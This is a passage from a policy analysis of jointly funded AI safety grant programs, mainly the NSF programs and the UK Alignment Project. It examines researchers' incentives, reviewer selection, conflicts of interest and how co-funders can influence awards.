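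One standard deviation is a modest change. In an online appendix, Myers describes a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A dengue vaccine trial in the same species would be an unusually similar next project. Work on a vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus (SIV), the monkey relative of HIV, would be a project of average similarity. The virologist would need about four times the expected funding to find the SIV project as attractive as the dengue trial.

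In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) estimates that it takes about $4 million in expected funding to get a scientist to change their research by 30%, a change that is common in the data. None of the NIH's common grant types is that large.

Myers also tested whether winning a targeted grant changed what people studied. The test compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. This separates the effect of the grant from the effect of being a better scientist. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

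A call therefore seems to select mainly researchers whose work is already close to its topic. That may be enough for a co-funder that wants to steer the program, because an earmarked track on deceptive models can change the portfolio even if the people it attracts already study them. The study also suggests that targeted calls attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost. But one round of grants will probably not create a new group of specialists.

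NIH staff told Myers that they used targeted calls to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio, but also that members of Congress pressed for research on particular diseases. The agency rarely limited a call to one such topic. When Congress asked for Zika research after the outbreak of 2016 and 2017, the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a call that covered many other pathogens. A lead agency could similarly add a co-funder's favorite subject to a long list.

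The cost estimates come from one agency in one field. Myers and Tham (2023) studied a related question in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, but did not repeat the NIH study. In a nationally representative survey of academic researchers, they randomly varied the terms of hypothetical grants and asked how each grant would affect respondents' research strategy. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks.

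The result is a reason to doubt that short grants will persuade many researchers to try something unfamiliar, although people may answer differently when the money is real, and taking risks is not the same as changing topic. The British institute recommended 6 to 24 months for Alignment Project grants in general and only 4 to 6 months for those it funded directly.

### What it would cost to move an AI researcher

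Suppose a researcher who studies errors in image classifiers is considering two calls. One is close to her current work and offers $500,000, with a 10% chance of winning. Its value to her before she applies is:

expected funding = size of grant × chance of winning = $500,000 × 0.10 = $50,000

The other call is about detecting deception in language models, one standard deviation further from her work. If Myers's estimate applied to her, she would need four times as much expected funding, or $200,000, to find it equally attractive. The agency could offer $2 million at the same odds, or keep the grant at $500,000 and raise her chance of winning to 40%. An earmarked track can raise her chances that much if it attracts few applicants, but the advantage shrinks as other researchers notice the better odds and apply.

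Actual programs offer much less than a larger change of research direction would cost. The Alignment Project funded 60 of more than 800 applications, a success rate of at most 7.5%, and the average grant was about £450,000. The expected funding per application was therefore at most about £34,000, or about $45,000 at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution. The NIH estimate for a 30% change of direction, $4 million, is almost 90 times as high. A strong applicant would have had better odds, but even a guaranteed grant of £1 million would have been only about a third of that estimate.

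Getting AI researchers to change topic may take less money than these figures indicate. In the biomedical sciences, a single piece of laboratory equipment routinely costs more than $100,000, and a scientist who changes topic may have to replace several. Someone who moves from image classifiers to language models can often keep using the same kind of rented computers. The Alignment Project also offered computing credits. AI methods change so quickly that researchers have to keep learning even if they never change topic.

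Even when equipment isn't an obstacle, researchers' specialized knowledge, preferences and colleagues tie them to a subject. AI companies also pay well, so a university researcher who is willing to change direction may choose a job in industry over a grant. For these reasons, AI researchers could be as hard to draw into a new subject as virologists, or harder.

The Alignment Project's list groups problems by discipline, so that a game theorist can find questions in game theory without first learning the history of AI alignment. If researchers apply mainly because a topic resembles their earlier work, a problem described well in the terms of their own field may attract more of them than a larger grant would. Writing such a description takes expertise that a lead agency may not have on its staff.

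## Choosing reviewers and handling conflicts of interest

A program can list deceptive models as a priority and still fund no work on them if the reviewers find the subject far-fetched. A co-funder's views can therefore influence the program through the choice of reviewers, even if the co-funder never asks for a say in choosing them. In a small field, the co-funder's former employees, grantees and co-authors may make up much of the panel.

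### How the NSF finds its reviewers

In the call for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, the NSF told applicants that a program officer and usually three to ten outside experts would review each proposal. The program officer picks the experts, typically from the proposal's references, recent publications and other reviewers' recommendations. Applicants could suggest reviewers or name people they didn't want, though the officer was free to ignore both lists. An applicant who distrusted the two foundations could have named people close to the foundations as reviewers to avoid.

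The NSF required a numbered list of everyone involved in a project, including postdoctoral researchers, unpaid collaborators and members of the project's advisory committee. Staff used the lists to check for conflicts of interest when selecting reviewers. Under the agency's general rules, a reviewer normally has a conflict if they have written a paper with an applicant in the past 48 months. A scientist with such a conflict can't review that applicant's proposal but can still review others.

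This system screens for ties between reviewers and applicants, and would miss most ties between reviewers and a co-funder. The NSF barred employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures from taking part in any proposal, even by writing a letter of support, but it put no such limit on people those organizations had funded. A professor with an Open Philanthropy grant could apply to the program or review for it. That is defensible, since the grant gives her no stake in which proposal wins, but if Open Philanthropy chose her because it liked her view of AI risk, she will probably favor proposals that reflect that view.

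The program officers' backgrounds may have mattered as much. Two of the four named in the call worked in the division of Computing and Communication Foundations, which covers formal verification. Officers tend to know the experts in their own fields, so the panels may have included more specialists in formal verification than in AI alignment. If so, the lead agency influenced the balance of the panels without any action by either foundation.

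### Fewer reviewers, each with more weight

In 2025, the NSF cut the minimum number of reviews from three to two, which makes the choice of each reviewer more important. If one reviewer rates a friend's proposal a full grade too high, the average rises by a third of a grade with three reviews and by half a grade with two. Program officers don't simply average the grades, but with two reviews they have only one other to compare a generous review with.

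A December 2025 staff memorandum (NSF, 2025) allows an NSF employee, including the program officer handling the proposal, to write one of a proposal's two reviews. The same officer could therefore choose the only outside reviewer, write the other review and recommend the award. The NSF limits employee reviews to "rare circumstances" in which the search for two outside reviews fails, and the employee must have relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. The memorandum also announced the end of the rule that let panelists ask to discuss a proposal the officer had set aside.

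The National Science Board's *National Science Foundation Merit Review For a Changing Landscape* (2025) offers some support for giving program officers this discretion. The board, which governs the NSF, called competition based on expert review the best way to award funds, but it also wanted program officers to have as much power as possible over decisions and the portfolio. The NSF's draft guidance, revised in October 2026, reaffirms merit review, according to FASEB's *Comments of the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology* (2026).

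### Who reviewed for the Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute used different people at each stage. Its research sponsors, the staff members who later coached shortlisted applicants, judged the quality of the short first applications. According to the plan the institute gave applicants, a "formal assessment panel" then reviewed the full applications and made recommendations, and a "Selection Board Panel" made the funding decisions. These panels are probably the expert reviewers and moderation board that the institute mentions in its account of the results.

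UK AISI kept the sponsors off the final panel to avoid "advocacy bias". Someone who has spent weeks improving a proposal will want it to win. The rule does not address the first stage, when the sponsors had not yet coached anyone but could already favor subjects they wanted to work on.

The panel was independent of the sponsors but not necessarily of the funders, so other employees of the institute or employees of a partner could have sat on it. UK AISI allowed partners to score applications by their own criteria, and a partner that did so could presumably have used its own staff.

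UK AISI told applicants only that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onward "to ensure fair assessment". Its application documents do not define a conflict or state when a reviewer must withdraw. The institute may well have had internal rules, as government departments normally do, but applicants could not check whether those rules covered ties to a partner.

| Role | Names published? |
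|---|---|
| NSF program officers | Yes, in the call |
| NSF reviewers | No; applicants and the two foundations receive reviews without names |
| Alignment Project advisers | Yes, seven people |
| Research sponsors | Shortlisted applicants meet their own sponsor; no public list of assignments |
| Expert reviewers and moderation board | No |
| Partners' own scorers, if any | No |

The NSF withholds names so that reviewers can criticize a colleague's work frankly. It may have been less strict with the foundations than the table suggests. The foundations' right to "observe the review process" seems to allow their staff to attend panel meetings, and any who did would have seen who the reviewers were.

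An agency can protect reviewers and still publish a list of everyone who reviewed for a program, without linking names to proposals, or the number of reviewers with ties to each co-funder. Neither program promised to do this in its call or application documents.

### Why ties are common in a small field

The career of Stanford researcher Surya Ganguli shows how the same people keep dealing with the same funders. In April 2022 he was one of the recipients of $16.6 million in alignment grants that Open Philanthropy recommended and Good Ventures lists. In 2026 he and Eva Silverstein won an Alignment Project grant to make AI training more predictable. If the NSF had wanted an academic reviewer for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems between those dates, he would have been an obvious candidate with a funding tie to the program's co-funders.

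The problem grows with the number of funders. Suppose each co-funder has employed, funded or worked with 10% of the qualified experts, and that these ties are independent of one another. The share of experts with no tie to any co-funder is then:

untied share = (1 − share tied to each co-funder) ^ number of co-funders

If each funder independently has ties to 10% of experts, then with two co-funders, as in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, 0.9² = 81% of experts have no ties to either. With the Alignment Project's 15 partners, the share without ties falls to 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%. The true share is probably higher, because funders tend to support the same well-known researchers, but this also makes the best-known experts the most likely to have ties.

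The Alignment Project had 101 full proposals to assess. If each proposal received three reviews and each reviewer took five proposals, the project would have needed about 61 reviewers (101 × 3 ÷ 5). If only 21% of experts had no ties, the institute would have had to start with a pool of about 290, and everyone without ties would have had to agree to review. Many suitable people had also applied for the money themselves.

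### Describing a pool of experts

A list of reviewers is easier to judge when each person's discipline, employer, funders, collaborators, and ties to applicants are known. Their disciplines indicate what the group can understand; their employers, funders, and collaborators indicate whose outlook it may share; and their ties to applicants point to specific conflicts.

The Alignment Project's advisory board is the only group that outsiders can try to check for conflicts of interest. The advisers' role is to guide the project's direction, and the UK AI Security Institute does not say that they review proposals. The institute's *How to apply* says grantees can get help from researchers, some of whom are advisers, so the advisers may also have a role after the award.

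The fields and employers below come mainly from the project's website, and the ties mainly from other public information. The institute doesn't list its advisers' past grants, so "none known" is weak evidence that no tie exists.

| Adviser | Field and listed post | Ties to partners | Tie to a known grantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrea Lincoln | Theoretical computer science, Boston University | None known | None known |
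| Buck Shlegeris | AI control; chief executive of Redwood Research | Co-wrote a 2024 paper with Anthropic researchers | None known |
| Marcelo Mattar | Psychology and neural science, New York University | None known | None known |
| Shafi Goldwasser | Cryptography and theory, UC Berkeley | None known | None known |
| Sydney Levine | Moral psychology; visiting scientist at Google DeepMind | None known; Google DeepMind is not a partner | None known |
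| Yoshua Bengio | Machine learning, Université de Montréal and Mila | Research posts with CIFAR and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency; Schmidt Sciences has funded LawZero | Founded LawZero |
| Zico Kolter | Machine learning, Carnegie Mellon University | Director of OpenAI | None known |

Five of the seven advisers hold university posts, all outside Britain. Two advisers study the mind, which fits the institute's wish to bring in cognitive science. None of the seven is an economist, although the research agenda has an area for economics and game theory. One of the three projects the institute highlighted in its results belongs to economists at Yale and MIT. If the institute had used only its advisers as reviewers, it would have had no specialist to judge that proposal.

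The advisers also seem to have been sympathetic to the institute's approach from the start. In their statements for the institute, Lincoln and Goldwasser both praise "approaches that seek to get provable guarantees", in sentences so alike that one was probably modeled on the other. Organizations normally pick advisers who believe in their projects, but that made this board unlikely to question whether provable guarantees are worth pursuing at all.

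Three of the seven reviewers have a known tie to at least one partner, but these ties differ a good deal. A co-author has little reason to protect a company's interests, while a director has a legal duty to their organization.

### Zico Kolter and OpenAI

OpenAI announced in August 2024 that Kolter had joined its board, and he later chaired the board's safety and security committee. After OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, he sat on the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls the commercial company and could attend that company's board meetings as an observer. The UK AI Security Institute describes him only as a professor and department head at Carnegie Mellon.

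The timing makes this tie less troubling than it looks. Kolter was on the advisory board by October 2025, when Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025) quoted a government announcement that named him. OpenAI became a partner the following February, after the institute had settled its research agenda and reviewed the proposals. Kolter could have influenced the first round, but OpenAI, where he was a director, had not yet publicly joined the fund.

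Advising on a later round would be different, because he would be helping to set the agenda of a fund that his own organization pays for. But he would also know more about AI safety inside a leading company than almost anyone else the institute could ask. A reasonable institute might keep him, list his OpenAI post next to his name and leave him out of discussions of OpenAI's contribution.

### Sydney Levine and Google DeepMind

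The institute lists Levine as a visiting research scientist at Google DeepMind, but "TBC", presumably "to be confirmed", appears next to her name. It could refer to the post or to her place on the board. Google DeepMind has not joined the Alignment Project, but the post would still connect her to a company that competes with several of the co-funders and has its own interest in which kinds of safety research become standard.

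### The grant to LawZero

Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that received one of the first 60 grants. It is developing what it calls Scientist AI, a system meant to be safe by design. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checking part to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive. The UK AI Security Institute put the project first among the three it described in detail.

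The institute identifies Bengio as LawZero's founder in its announcement of the grants. The project's website lists him as an adviser but gives only his posts at the university and at Mila, so readers need both pages to see that an adviser's organization won a grant.

Bengio's ties to both the institute and LawZero are real, but they are not evidence of a breach. Nothing in the institute's published documents suggests that he saw LawZero's application, commented on it or had a vote. He is one of the most cited scientists in the world, and LawZero works on the problem the fund was created for, so an independent panel could easily have chosen the project on merit. If the institute had barred its advisers' organizations from applying, it would have lost either a strong applicant or a strong adviser.

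Bengio's advisory role could have given him an advantage before the vote. An adviser who comments on a research agenda before publication knows what the funder wants before other applicants do, and the Alignment Project gave those applicants only six weeks to apply. The adviser may also, in good faith, recommend the approach he already believes in. Recusal from the review would not undo either advantage. To judge whether Bengio had one, outsiders would need to know when the institute consulted him and on what, and whether it had a rule for advisers who applied. The published agenda does not list him as an author or give any other sign of his involvement.

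The grant announcement could have resolved most of these questions with a short note that LawZero's founder advises the project and took no part in assessing the application, if that was the case.

### What closeness does to a reviewer's judgment

Research on grant review helps show what a funder gains and loses by excluding reviewers with ties. None of the main studies examines ties to a co-funder, so their results apply only indirectly to jointly funded AI safety programs.

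In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Danielle Li studied almost 100,000 NIH grant applications. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work. Close reviewers might favor an applicant out of loyalty to their field, or because they can tell that the work is good. To separate these explanations, Li compared applicants who had the same number of close reviewers on the panel but different numbers among its permanent members, who carry more weight than temporary ones. Li then used later publications and citations to estimate the quality of each application.

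Close reviewers raised an applicant's chances whatever the quality of the work, but they also made the panel better at telling good proposals from bad ones in their area. Li estimated that excluding them would lower the quality of the research the NIH funds by 2% to 3%. Because the benefit of their expertise only slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, the study is better evidence against a blanket ban than it is for treating closeness as harmless.

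*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports the opposite kind of bias. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, and also to highly novel ones. The researchers ran a real grant competition at a leading American medical school and randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 expert evaluators, who did not know who had written them.

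The two results are compatible. NIH reviewers knew the applicants and had a lasting interest in how much money their field received. Boudreau's evaluators didn't know the applicants' names and had little stake in the outcome, so their expertise mainly made them better at spotting flaws. On an AI safety panel, a specialist in AI control might therefore mark down a control proposal that a generalist would rate highly. The Alignment Project scored innovation and wanted ideas from people new to the field, so the finding on novelty suggests its reviewers may have penalized a quality the call requested.

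In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), 43 reviewers assessed 25 real applications under conditions that copied the NIH's procedure. They did not agree on the applications' quality, in their scores or in their written comments, or on how many weaknesses should produce a given score. An application's result seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on what it proposed.

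Pier's applications were all strong, since the NIH had funded every one of them, some only after revision. The result therefore doesn't show that whoever picks the reviewers largely picks the winners in every competition. Reviewers can agree that 25 proposals are good and still rank them differently. *When Zero May Not Be Zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) used NIH data on the full range of applications and found agreement above 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It also showed that agreement tends to vanish when only the best applications are compared.

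This suggests that the choice of reviewers for the Alignment Project mattered most at the final stage. Reviewers of the more than 800 short applications would probably have agreed on many of the weak ones. The 101 that advanced were much more alike in quality, so a different panel could have chosen a noticeably different 60.

Unclear criteria can add to the disagreement. In the survey that the National Science Board reported, 96% of respondents found the NSF's intellectual merit criterion clear, but only 53% found the broader impacts criterion clear. The four extra safety criteria in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems were more specific, which should have helped reviewers agree.

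The NIH may soon stop reporting fine distinctions that its reviewers can't reliably make. At least three reviewers now score each application from 1 to 9, the panel generally discusses the top half, and NIH averages the final scores of all the panel's members, according to its *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026). The agency has proposed replacing the published average with three categories: "most competitive" for the top 25%, "competitive" for the next 25%, and "not discussed" for the rest, according to Mondaq's *End Of The Score?* (2026). Mondaq warns that this would give officials more discretion. In a jointly funded program, such categories would also make it easier to pick a co-funder's favorite from the top group without appearing to overrule anyone.

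### Exclude, balance or disclose

Excluding everyone with a tie to any co-funder is the easiest rule to explain to the public. It makes sense for a program with one company as a partner, especially if the research could embarrass that company. In a program with 15 partners, it would remove many of the people who understand the proposals best, and Li's results suggest that the program would fund weaker projects as a result. The remaining reviewers would not be neutral either, because they would include both newcomers and people who had avoided these funders over disagreements with them.

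Under disclosure and recusal, reviewers list their ties and withdraw from the proposals those ties affect. They can still apply their expertise to the other proposals. This works well for ties to individual applicants, such as a former student or business partner, but poorly for an outlook that reviewers share. If six of seven reviewers had once held grants from the same foundation, there might be no conflict over any single proposal, but the panel would still tend to see the field as that foundation does.

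A program officer can balance a panel by limiting how many members have ties to the same co-funder and adding people from neighboring fields who have no such ties. Given Boudreau's results, these outsiders may also give higher ratings than specialists to good proposals. But an official has to decide which views need balancing, and panelists chosen to represent different camps may bargain over projects instead of judging them.

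For a small field, the best rule probably combines all three, with the strictest treatment for the strongest ties:

- A co-funder's current employees and directors should not score proposals for pooled money. In parallel funding, they can score for their own organization, provided that applicants know.
- Reviewers should disclose grants, jobs and joint work involving any co-funder over a fixed period, such as the 48 months that the NSF uses for co-authors. They should withdraw where the co-funder has a specific interest in a proposal, for example because it tests the company's product.
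- No more than a set share of any panel, perhaps a third, should have ties to the same co-funder.
- Advisers who help to write a call should either not apply in that round or have their role disclosed when they do, and should stay out of the review.

The limit of a third is a judgment, since no study has tested such a rule in a jointly funded program. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems could probably have met it easily. The Alignment Project might have found it harder, because a reviewer can become connected to a funder when a new partner joins, as one of the project's advisers did when OpenAI joined.

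## Making the award decision when several funders have a say

After reviewers scored the proposals, the NSF alone decided which ones to fund in both of its programs. It let two foundations observe the review, but not Amazon. The UK AI Security Institute let every funder in the Alignment Project score applications, but it did not tell applicants how much those scores would count.

### What the program documents allow

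| Program | Wording on the co-funders' role | What they could see before the decision | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness in AI | Amazon "will not play a role in the selection of proposals for award" | Summary counts | NSF |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | The foundations "will only observe the review process" | Proposals and reviews, though the timing is unclear | NSF |
| Alignment Project | Each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria" | Full applications | A "Selection Board Panel", though funders may also choose what they pay for |

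In its 2021 call for Fairness in AI proposals, the NSF barred Amazon from taking part in the review, even as an observer. Before the decision, Amazon would learn only the number of proposals, the number of organizations submitting them and the number of proposals that received each rating. Afterwards, the NSF would send Amazon the winners' names, email addresses, institutions and budget requests so that it could pay its share.

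Applicants wrote a single budget, and the NSF and Amazon were to tell the winners later how they would split the cost. The call does not make clear who decided the split, so Amazon may have been able to pay for most of one project and little of another. That would not have changed which teams won, but it could have left some winners more dependent on Amazon.

The foundations behind Safe Learning-Enabled Systems had observer rights. They could watch the review and read proposals and reviews, but they could not score or vote. The NSF promised them access to information "such as unattributed reviews and panel summaries". Unattributed reviews omit the reviewer's name, and panel summaries record the main points of the reviewers' discussion.

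Observer rights let a donor check what its money pays for. The foundations probably could not attach binding conditions to their gift, so the reviews were a good basis for deciding whether to give again. The foundations' staff could also learn who wanted to work on AI safety, what those people proposed and what experts thought of it, even when the NSF turned the proposal down. The clause on observers did not stop a foundation from later funding a rejected applicant with its own money.

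The NSF did not specify whether the foundations would see the reviews before or after the program officer made a recommendation. If the foundations saw them before, a casual remark from an observer could have affected the result. Even a silent observer might have had an effect, because a panelist who hoped for a grant from Open Philanthropy might hesitate to criticize the kind of work it likes. There is no evidence that either happened. An agency can prevent such remarks, and reduce the influence of a silent observer, by keeping observers out of the panel meeting and giving them the reviews only after the recommendation is final.

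In the Alignment Project, the partners could score the full applications after an independent panel had assessed them. UK AISI's guidance on this step continues, "Based on this review(s), final funding decisions will be made", without specifying who makes them. In its answers to applicants' questions, UK AISI named the Selection Board Panel as the decision-maker in one place and "the review committee" in another. A partner's score could therefore have been advice to a single board, a basis for choosing which projects that partner would fund, or a test that every project had to pass.

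The partners did have one limited veto. UK AISI reserved the right, for itself and its partners, to remove an application if the applicant's information did not satisfy their "due diligence" requirements. These checks cover matters such as legal registration, fraud and financial health, so they are poorly suited to steering research. But the institute warned that applicants might face further checks, which it did not describe.

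### From more than 800 applications to 60 grants

Applicants to the Alignment Project's first round could be rejected at either of two stages. The counts below come from the UK AI Security Institute, and the information about who judged the first stage comes from its published plan.

| Stage | Who judged | Entered | Advanced | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting | Research sponsors from the institute | More than 800 | 101 | Less than 13% |
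| Final decision | Expert reviewers and a moderation board | 101 | 60 | 59% |
| Whole round | | More than 800 | 60 | Less than 7.5% |

Shortlisting cut the field from 800 to 400, then to 200, then to about 100. The final decision removed fewer than half of those left, so making the shortlist raised an applicant's chance of an award from about 1 in 13 to 3 in 5. Applicants reached the shortlist with very little text, as the first application allowed 500 words on the problem, 500 on the planned results and 200 on the budget.

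UK AISI also planned to decide quickly. Applications closed just before midnight on 10 September 2025, and it scheduled the results for 17 September, five working days later. That is 160 applications a day, or eight per sponsor if 20 sponsors had split the work and each application had been read once. UK AISI may have started on early applications before the deadline or taken longer than planned, but the schedule left little time to argue over an unusual idea.

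At the institute's webinar, an applicant asked how many proposals would get through. UK AISI answered that it had no quota and would shortlist proposals according to "the likelihood of funding success". This is reasonable because coaching a team that has no chance wastes everyone's time. But it also gave a sponsor who knew the partners' preferences a reason to consider them, so a co-funder could have influenced the shortlist without reading any applications.

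Shortlisted teams had four weeks, from 17 September to 15 October, to write a full application with the help of a research sponsor. The sponsor could comment on methods, risks and feasibility, help fit the budget to the research, and do a final check of the application. According to the UK AI Security Institute, teams also worked on their "theory of change", an account of how the research would lead to safer AI. The institute's staff had therefore advised teams on what to study and how before any partner could score a proposal, and a partner that wanted a different project could only give the proposal a low score.

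The first stage was probably more important than the final one, because it probably rejected more applications that other judges might have saved. Roughly 700 applications failed at the first stage and only 41 at the second. Even if other judges might have saved all 41, the first stage had more such rejections if they might also have saved more than 6% of the 700 (41 ÷ 700). That seems likely with applications this short and a schedule this tight.

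The late money also made the final decision less selective. At an average of about £450,000 a project, the £15 million the institute had at launch would have paid for about 33 projects, a third of the shortlist. With £27 million, it could pay for 60.

### Can OpenAI's statement and the scoring rule both be true?

When OpenAI joined, it wrote that its funding "does not create a new program or selection process, nor influence the existing process". The guidance for applicants had said that each funder "may" score their work. The two statements are compatible because scoring was optional. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI, which joined after the expert reviews, did not score any applications.

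In that case, the institute could have gone down its ranking until the money ran out, and OpenAI's contribution would have let it fund a dozen or so more teams without changing the order. Those teams would have received grants because of OpenAI's money, but the institute would have picked them.

OpenAI's wording is weaker than it first appears, though. The "existing process" already let funders score proposals, so a company could score them and still claim that it had followed the process without influencing it. OpenAI probably didn't mean this, because it also described the projects as "already-vetted" and praised the institute's ability to direct the money. But it didn't say that nobody at OpenAI had read or scored an application, which would have settled the matter.

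The statement also covers only one partner. Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences had belonged to the coalition since the launch, so they had permission to score throughout the first round. The institute's grant announcement does not mention whether they did.

### Who paid for which project?

One applicant asked which organization was ultimately funding the Alignment Project. UK AISI replied that a coalition of partners funded it and that the institute led it. Both versions of the institute's Q&A document for applicants predate the awards, so neither shows which funder supported which project.

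The answers suggest that the partners kept some of their money separate. On 30 July 2025, UK AISI recommended a length of four to six months for every project. Two weeks later, it applied that range only to projects "funded directly by AISI". It also told companies that only certain funders would accept them, and that they might receive venture capital, in which an investor buys a share of the business. Such investors normally want to choose the companies themselves.

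The contracts also suggest that the funders did not put all their money into one budget. According to the AI Security Institute, its own grant agreement was standard and not open to negotiation, but other funders could "issue different terms and conditions". With a single budget, they would have had little need for separate agreements.

For only four projects do the program's partners clearly identify who paid. Davidson (2025), in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, reported within a week of the launch that CIFAR would contribute up to $1 million on behalf of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, all of it for Canadian research. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, names the four projects that CIFAR's program funded:

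- Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto is using game theory to look for safety guarantees when several AI systems act together.
- Linglong Kong of the University of Alberta is studying whether corrective training after a system is in use can be trusted to remove bad behavior.
- Yonatan Kahn, also at Toronto, is using simulated physics data to test how AI systems learn.
- Bei Jiang, also at Alberta, is adapting statistical tools for rare events to estimate failures that ordinary tests would miss.

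Amii, an Alberta research institute where Kong and Jiang are fellows, also credits CIFAR's program with funding their two projects (Amii, 2026). Each of the four teams receives $165,000 for one year, with a possible second, so the first year totals $660,000. Extending all four at the same rate would bring the total to $1.32 million. CIFAR's $1 million would cover only two extensions, so CIFAR would have to choose which teams to extend.

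This is parallel funding, with a condition on nationality that CIFAR made public while applications were still open. The funding arrangement doesn't show who chose the four, however. CIFAR could have picked them from the shortlist by its own criteria, or the British board could have chosen its 60 winners and sent the Canadian ones to CIFAR for payment. The four may not even be among the 60, because the UK AI Security Institute now puts the number of funded projects at "over 60".

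### Six proposals and £3 million

A small invented program illustrates the difference between these arrangements. Six teams, A to F, each ask for £1 million. A public panel ranks A first and F last. The program has £3 million, with £2 million from public funds and £1 million from a co-funder that particularly likes D.

If the funders pool their money and follow the ranking, they fund A, B and C. If they fund in parallel, the agency pays for A and B, the co-funder pays for D, and C gets nothing. The co-funder has changed one of the three awards, in proportion to its share of the money.

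If the co-funder chooses A instead, the agency no longer has to pay for A and can spend its £2 million on B and C. The co-funder had complete freedom to choose, but because it agreed with the panel, the program funds the same three projects as it would with pooled money. An outsider could therefore infer very little about the co-funder's influence from the logo on project A.

A co-funder that knows the ranking can do better. If its favorite is A and its second choice is D, it could pay for A, in which case A, B and C are funded. But if it leaves A to the agency and pays for D, both of its favorites are funded. The agency could prevent this by making the co-funder choose before seeing the panel's ranking. A funder that joins after the review can still use this strategy if it can see the results.

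Scoring can have the same effect with pooled money. Let the panel rate C half a point above D, and let the co-funder rate D two points above C while agreeing with the panel about the rest. If the program averages the two sets of scores with weights, D overtakes C when:

co-funder's weight × co-funder's lead for D > panel's weight × panel's lead for C

With a weight of one third, the left side is 1/3 × 2 = 0.67 and the right side is 2/3 × 0.5 = 0.33, so D wins. D would still win, by 0.42 to 0.395, if the co-funder's weight were only 21%, about OpenAI's share of the Alignment Project. Nothing suggests that the institute weighted scores by money. But when proposals are close, as they often are on a shortlist, a co-funder with a small weight and a strong opinion can decide which one wins.

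A veto over pooled money is even more powerful. The co-funder can block C so that A, B and D are funded, or block A so that B, C and D are funded. With unlimited vetoes, it can reject the panel's first three choices and leave the agency with D, E and F, even though the co-funder paid for only one of them.

| Arrangement | Co-funder's action | Projects funded |
|---|---|---|
| No co-funder, £2M | None | A, B |
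| Pooled funding | None | A, B, C |
| Parallel funding | Pays for D | A, B, D |
| Parallel funding | Pays for A | A, B, C |
| Pooled funding with weighted scores | Scores D well above C | A, B, D |
| Pooled funding with one veto | Blocks C | A, B, D |
| Pooled funding with one veto | Blocks A | B, C, D |
| Pooled funding with unlimited vetoes | Blocks A, B and C | D, E, F |

A co-funder might never have to use its veto. If officials know that it dislikes a proposal, they may leave that proposal off the list to avoid a dispute, and the minutes would then record no veto. Even in a British department, which has more legal freedom than the NSF to share decisions, officials would have to keep the final say, so a co-funder's veto would be a strong objection that they could overrule.

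### Shared decisions or public control?

The first row of the table shows the best argument for giving co-funders a say. If the co-funder will pay only for work it has chosen, the agency can have either A, B and D or just A and B. C would go unfunded either way, and the public gets D without paying for it. This argument fails if the co-funder would have given the money without choosing the work, as Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures did.

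Funders can also correct for each other's tastes. A proposal with a 30% chance of pleasing any one funder has a 66% chance of pleasing at least one of three (1 − 0.7³) if they judge independently. Sharing the decision helps unusual projects that one panel dislikes and another loves, though it doesn't create more grants. It may also protect researchers from political interference, because a co-funder with its own money can still pay for a project that an official refused for reasons other than quality. The benefit shrinks if the funders listen to the same advisers, which is likely in a field as small as AI safety.

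Expertise is a weaker reason to let funders help choose grantees, at least for the AI companies in this program. They know a great deal about how advanced models fail, but OpenAI justified its grant by the need for ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organization's roadmap", and it accepted that the leading companies have no special advantage in many kinds of useful research. Both points are good reasons to let someone else choose. If the agency needs a company's technical knowledge, it can ask for a written opinion on a specific point and do the scoring itself.

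One advantage of public control is that applicants know what they have to prove. The NSF published its criteria, including the four it added for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, and promised every applicant the reviews and an explanation of the decision. An applicant to the Alignment Project could meet all five published criteria and still lose because of a partner's undisclosed criterion. The applicant might also have to show unpublished ideas to a company that works on the same problem, so some researchers will leave out their best idea or not apply.

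When officials alone decide, the public knows whom to hold responsible. But officials have preferences too, and a co-funder that only observes can do little about a bad choice. When the co-funder is a company, this accountability matters more than the company's expertise, especially if the research could help or hurt its products. A foundation or a second government has less to gain from a particular result, so the case for letting it choose is stronger.

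If partners do choose projects, they should use only their own money and pick only from proposals that the public panel has already found good enough to fund. In the invented program, the co-funder could pay for D if the panel thought it deserved a grant, but could not fund F if the panel had found it unsound. The call should include each partner's criteria, and the list of awards should name who chose each project and who paid for it.

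## What co-funders keep after the award

The NSF chose the Fairness in AI projects without Amazon's involvement, but Amazon could then question the winning teams about their work and use their inventions for free. The foundations that co-funded Safe Learning-Enabled Systems could observe the selection, and afterwards they received only information. In the Alignment Project, each partner may write its own terms.

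| | Fairness in AI | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | Amazon may require its own; the NSF does not share the reports it receives | The NSF shares information from annual and final reports with the foundations | Monthly reports to the department on projects it funds |
| Meetings | Up to two a year with industry present, plus any that Amazon requires | One a year | Check-ins with the institute's staff |
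| Payment | Amazon pays its share under its own agreement | The NSF pays the whole grant | The department pays in arrears; partners may set other terms |
| Right to use results | Free license for the NSF and Amazon | No license for the foundations in the call | Free license for the department |

### Reports and meetings in the American programs

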